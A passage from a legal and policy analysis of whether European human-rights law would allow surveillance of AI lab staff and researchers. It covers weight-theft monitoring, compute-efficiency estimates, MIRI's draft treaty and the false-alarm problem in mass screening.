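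National courts must now consider in such disputes whether the employer gave clear notice in advance, how much it monitored and for how long, and whether it had legitimate reasons. Reading the content of messages requires a stronger reason than recording when someone sent them. The courts must also consider whether less intrusive methods were available, how the monitoring affected the employee, and what safeguards existed.

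A laboratory that guards its weights can meet these requirements fairly easily. Before monitoring starts, it could tell employees that it will log every access to the weights and raise an alarm when someone moves an unusually large file. The system would cover only the servers that hold the weights, and only a small security team would see the logs. That would protect the company's most valuable asset without anyone reading private messages. Recording every keystroke or scanning all staff chats for signs of disloyalty would be far more intrusive, and a notice in the employment contract would not be enough to justify it.

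Employers may monitor staff secretly in exceptional cases. In *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019), a supermarket manager installed hidden cameras near the tills for ten days after noticing large losses. The Grand Chamber found no violation, stressing that the manager had a reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct and that the losses were considerable. An AI company that found an unexplained copy of its weights could probably watch the affected servers secretly for a short time. The mere possibility that an employee might someday steal would not justify permanent secret monitoring.

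A statute that required all laboratories to log access to dangerous models and report confirmed thefts to the state would have a good chance of surviving a legal challenge, but a duty to report every employee who seemed unhappy would be unlikely to survive one.

### A warrant against one engineer

Suppose the alarm goes off, and the log shows that an engineer's account copied 800 gigabytes of model weights at two in the morning. A camera shows her at the terminal. The company reports the theft, and the police then discover that she rented chips under a false name and received a large payment from abroad.

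Tapping the phone of a researcher suspected of stealing model weights is the easiest kind of monitoring to defend. A judge can check the evidence against her before anyone listens to her calls, and that evidence amounts to the reasonable suspicion that *Zakharov* requires. Stealing the weights would already be a crime in most countries, so the police would not need a new offence of dangerous research. The tap may also be necessary, since the company's logs record what she took but not who is buying it. National security could strengthen the case if the model were dangerous, but the warrant would not depend on a court accepting that AI threatens the nation.

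The judge would still have to limit the surveillance. The warrant could cover her phone and messaging accounts for one month, and the police would have to ask the judge for more time. They would need rules for removing calls to her lawyer and for destroying material unrelated to the theft. Secretly installing software on her laptop would require stronger reasons than an ordinary phone tap, particularly in Germany. The authorities should tell her about the surveillance once doing so would no longer endanger the investigation, so that she could challenge it.

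The judge should refuse the same warrant if the police could show only that she had resigned from the company, travelled to China and written online that Europe regulates AI too strictly. The warrant should also not cover her colleagues, even those who are her friends. If the police learned from the intercepted calls that one of them had agreed to switch off the alarm, they could use that evidence to ask the judge for a warrant against him.

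## What if dangerous AI could be trained with little computing power?

Monitoring data centres works only while the most capable AI models take thousands of specialised chips to train. If a far more efficient method were discovered, a dangerous project might fit in a university laboratory or a spare bedroom, and it would not appear in data centres' customer registers or usage logs. A government that still wanted to find it would have to monitor people and their ideas.

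### How big a computer is a brain?

The main reason to take this possibility seriously is that the human brain learns to do science without a data centre. Steven Byrnes (2023), an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like algorithms, estimates in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* how much computing power it would take to match the brain. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on at most about one signal a second. Byrnes allows one calculation per signal, or 10¹⁴ a second in total. In early 2023, a single Nvidia RTX 4090, an expensive graphics card for gamers, could already do nearly that many.

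Byrnes therefore saw a 75% chance that a single gaming PC with this card could run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. The estimate assumes that programmers know the right algorithm, which nobody has yet found, and have had about three years to improve it.

Training could take little computation too. Byrnes points out that a newborn becomes a competent 20-year-old engineer using only about 20 times the computation that the engineer's brain does in one year of work. An extrapolation from language models gave a ratio of several hundred million. If brain-like AI had the human ratio, people could train it on hardware that no authority can trace.

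Many of the objections concern memory. Byrnes first guessed that an adult brain stores about 10 gigabytes, then raised this to 100 gigabytes in 2024 because of a man said to have memorised some 9,000 books. One commenter under *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, an engineer who works on AI chips, estimated 68 terabytes, assuming one byte per synapse. That would take about 960 data-centre chips, costing perhaps $50 million. Byrnes replied that a program need not copy every connection in the brain, but also accepts that researchers may miss whatever makes the brain efficient and compensate with far more hardware.

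Whether data-centre monitoring would still work also depends on how much computation learning requires, which is disputed. Byrnes assumes about one calculation per synapse per second, while the researcher known as Davidad thinks learning requires about 1,000. Over 3 × 10⁸ seconds of learning, or roughly ten years, Byrnes's assumption gives a training run of 3 × 10²² FLOP and Davidad's gives 3 × 10²⁵. The larger run is above the EU AI Act's existing notification threshold. Sixteen H100s, a common type of Nvidia AI chip, could finish the smaller one in about three weeks.

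### Cheaper training in small steps

Compute needs could also fall gradually, without any such discovery. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, relies partly on this argument. MIRI's paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² FLOP in a little over four years.

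The rate is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) lists three estimates that put the halving time at six to eight months, which fits MIRI's figure. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) suggests a much faster fall, perhaps to a twentieth in the following year, with a plausible range from a half to a two-hundredth. One critic replied that this result depends mainly on a few models whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for poor algorithms.

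Other research suggests the opposite. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested important innovations in small experiments and could explain less than a tenfold efficiency gain, out of an estimated 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They attribute most of the progress to a few methods that help more as training runs get larger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* works out what this means for regulation. By the paper's figures, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, but would have risen only 155-fold if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Forethought concludes that a cap on training runs would work better than people had thought, and that there is less need to ban and monitor research.

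A researcher who challenged such monitoring in court could use this as evidence that a cap on compute would be enough. The government would have to explain why it believed the faster estimates.

### What MIRI's agreement would monitor

The draft agreement dates from November 2025 and starts with the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's notification threshold, and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Permitted runs above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, who would check the code. Smaller runs would need no permission.

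Any connected group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. They would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The limit therefore works well against today's methods, but a laboratory with an algorithm as efficient as Byrnes expects could break the rules in three weeks on unmonitored chips.

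Article VIII deals with this by restricting research on methods that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or sharply reduce the compute it needs, on ways of spreading training over many sites, and on better AI chips. An international technical body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which states must monitor and make available for review, and "banned" research, which nobody may fund, teach or publish. MIRI would leave medical diagnosis and other specific applications unrestricted, but wants to be able to add fields such as brain-inspired AI to the restrictions.

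To check that researchers comply, Article IX would require each state to have an agency that knows who works on topics close to the restricted ones and penalises violations. The article also provides for employment checks, interviews by American and Chinese officials, and auditors from both countries in high-risk organisations.

Article X adds intelligence gathering, including by satellite, hacking and signal interception. It also protects whistleblowers and their families from retaliation, cancels confidentiality agreements that would silence them, and offers them asylum. If there is credible information about a suspicious site, the United States and China can jointly order an inspection, and the host country must grant access within 24 hours.

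### Would Articles VIII to X pass in Europe?

A European government that joined the treaty could not defend its measures just by citing it. In *Kadi* (2008), the Court of Justice annulled an EU regulation that froze a man's assets, as far as it concerned him, even though the regulation carried out decisions made under the UN Security Council. A treaty on AI would have no better claim to override the Charter.

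The research ban would have trouble meeting the requirement of legality. A doctoral student can't easily tell whether a faster training method would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). It helps that the technical body would answer researchers' questions, but in urgent cases its director could also change the boundaries of restricted research with immediate effect for 30 days. The student might then learn that an experiment run the day before was now illegal. A European law would have to require that each change be published, and punish only work done after publication.

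The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation intends to create superintelligence. This presumption would conflict with the presumption of innocence in Article 6 of the Convention if a criminal court had to apply it to a student who had only miscounted her FLOP, and she could not rebut it.

Article 13 of the Charter would require the ban on teaching and publishing to be much narrower. It might allow a ban on releasing one tested method that cuts the computing power needed for training a thousandfold. But a ban on most improvements to general-purpose AI would cover a large part of computer science, including work that lets existing models run on less computing power.

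The draft does not explain what happens to a researcher who refuses an interview. If a state made the interviews compulsory, it would have to limit how prosecutors could use the answers. In *Saunders v. the United Kingdom* (1996), government inspectors legally required a company director to answer questions, and prosecutors then used his answers at his criminal trial. The Strasbourg Court found the trial unfair.

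Covert surveillance of people in neighbouring fields would be harder to defend than interviews. In 2024 the German Federal Constitutional Court ruled that a power to watch a potentially dangerous person's contacts was unconstitutional where police did not suspect the contacts themselves. A neuroscientist whose work is only close to a restricted topic has an even weaker link to any danger.

The rules on sharing information probably conflict most clearly with European law. Under Article IX, sensitive personal information is to be kept as confidential as possible, but Article X requires the technical body to give everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. The Federal Constitutional Court (2016) held that German authorities may share data abroad only if they respect limits on what it may be used for and ensure that the recipient will handle it in accordance with the rule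 of law. So Germany could hardly send a list of its AI researchers to a body that had to pass it on to China.

The inspections are easier to bring within human-rights limits. A judge can decide within 24 hours whether to allow a search of a laboratory or, for a programmer working alone, a home. But the judge would have to see enough of the intelligence behind the search request to assess it, and foreign agencies might not want to share that intelligence.

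Whistleblower protection fits European law best. The AI Act already extends EU whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act, and the state learns only what someone inside a project chooses to tell it. This works well for a company with 300 employees, but a programmer working alone has no colleagues who could report the project.

### More necessary, but less effective

If dangerous AI could be trained with little computing power, the government would have a stronger case that monitoring developers is necessary, because less intrusive alternatives, such as counting rented chips or metering hardware, would not find a project that needed only 16 chips or a few gaming PCs. Gamers and other buyers had reportedly bought 130,000 RTX 4090 cards by January 2023, so a list of owners would hardly narrow the search.

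The same facts would weaken the government's case that monitoring is suitable. MIRI concedes in the draft agreement that a small project might involve only a few researchers and ordinary hardware, and that verifying a research ban would be complex. Someone who develops an algorithm alone may send no revealing messages and rent no computing power. Courts do not require a measure to catch everyone, so a government might still pass this test. But a measure that finds few projects gives a judge little benefit to weigh against the intrusion.

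The number of people affected would also grow. Beyond the 5,000 or so technical staff at the top AI companies, MIRI counts about 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions with at least basic technical knowledge of AI. A state could concentrate on the 5,000 if only the top companies could build a dangerous model, but it would have no good reason to stop there if a clever outsider could build one at home. MIRI does not want to go that far. It doubts that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and calls doing so "certainly not morally desirable".

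### 5,000 false alarms for 50 real cases

When a state monitors a large group to find a few offenders, even accurate software can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose software monitors 500,000 people who know enough to train AI, and 50 of them are secretly working on a dangerous model. The software detects 99% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would correctly flag about 50 people and wrongly flag about 5,000, so roughly 99 out of every 100 people investigated would have done nothing wrong.

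The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

| Scenario | Correct flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 people, 50 real cases, 99% detection, 1% false alarms | 50 | 5,000 |
| False alarms fall to 0.1% | 50 | 500 |
| False alarms rise to 10% | 50 | 50,000 |
| Detection falls to 50% | 25 | 5,000 |
| Only five real cases exist | 5 | 5,000 |
| 50 companies, one real case, 99% detection, 1% false alarms | 1 | Fewer than 1 |

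Better detection would barely help, because even software that caught every project would find at most one more. The state would need software that flags far fewer innocent people. That would be hard to build, because the state has no past cases of secret superintelligence projects to learn from. Repeated searches would flag more innocent people, about 57,000 within a year if the software ran every month and its mistakes fell on people at random.

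A false-alarm rate of 1% may also be optimistic. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, German police searched databases for Islamist "sleepers", terrorists living inconspicuously. *Verdict on dragnet searches*, by the German anti-discrimination organisation BUG, reports that the authorities analysed the data of 200,000 to 300,000 people between 2001 and 2003. About 32,000 of them, more than one in ten, matched the profile of a Muslim man aged 18 to 40, born in certain countries, who was or had been a student. A profile of AI researchers who own several graphics cards and have stopped publishing might do no better, since it would also fit researchers who stopped because they had moved to a bank or had a baby.

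With 50 companies, the state hardly needs the software, because inspectors could visit each one every year. A company that had done nothing wrong would lose a few days to the inspection but wouldn't come under suspicion.

### Can the stakes outweigh the false alarms?

Supporters of monitoring can reasonably reply that missing a dangerous project seems far worse than 5,000 mistaken investigations. Even if the project had only a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth, the expected loss would be 8,000 lives. MIRI thinks the danger is much greater. It cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

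The reply is right that the number of false alarms doesn't settle the matter, because what happens to the people flagged also matters. 5,000 mistakes may be tolerable if an official just reads each person's published papers and closes the file, but they would be unacceptable if a flag led to a phone tap or the loss of a job. The Court of Justice tolerated the many false flags in the air-passenger scheme on the condition that a person checked each one.

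The reply is weak because it depends on a probability that nobody can measure and no judge could check. The chance might be one in a million or one in a trillion, and at one in a trillion the expected loss is less than a hundredth of a life. The argument also has no natural limit, because it would justify watching anyone by any method if the possible catastrophe were large enough.

European courts have generally required evidence that a feared harm may happen, however large the harm would be. The Federal Constitutional Court (2006) ruled in favour of a Moroccan student who challenged the German search for sleepers. It held that such searches require a specific danger, even when they are meant to protect people's lives or the security of the state. A general threat, such as the one that had existed since 11 September, was not enough. A general fear that someone might discover how to build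 superintelligence with little computing power would be an even weaker justification.

The Federal Constitutional Court (2010) also considered a complaint from a German woman who feared that experiments at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. It dismissed the complaint as inadmissible because she had not substantiated it. According to the news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), she was "unable to give a coherent account" of how the disaster would come about, and scientists overwhelmingly saw no danger. The scale of the feared disaster did not excuse her from explaining how it would happen. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* describes a later German ruling that relied on CERN's own safety reports.

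A government worried about AI would be in a better position than she was, since many experts share its concern and can explain how a disaster might happen. But their concern is mostly about powerful AI in general. The claim that someone could build it on a few chips depends on an algorithm that nobody has found and on estimates that differ by a factor of 1,000. This evidence may be enough to justify a precautionary duty to report certain experiments, given the German ruling on genetically modified crops, but it would not meet the Court of Justice's requirement that a state have solid grounds before storing everyone's communications records.

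The evidence could change quickly. Suppose a university group trained a model on eight chips that matched the best commercial systems, and told the authorities before publishing. The danger would be specific, and the state could question the ten people involved, protect their files and ask a court to delay publication, without having to watch the other 499,990 people. If the group had already put its method online, the danger would be just as real, but thousands of people might have copied the method before any surveillance could begin.
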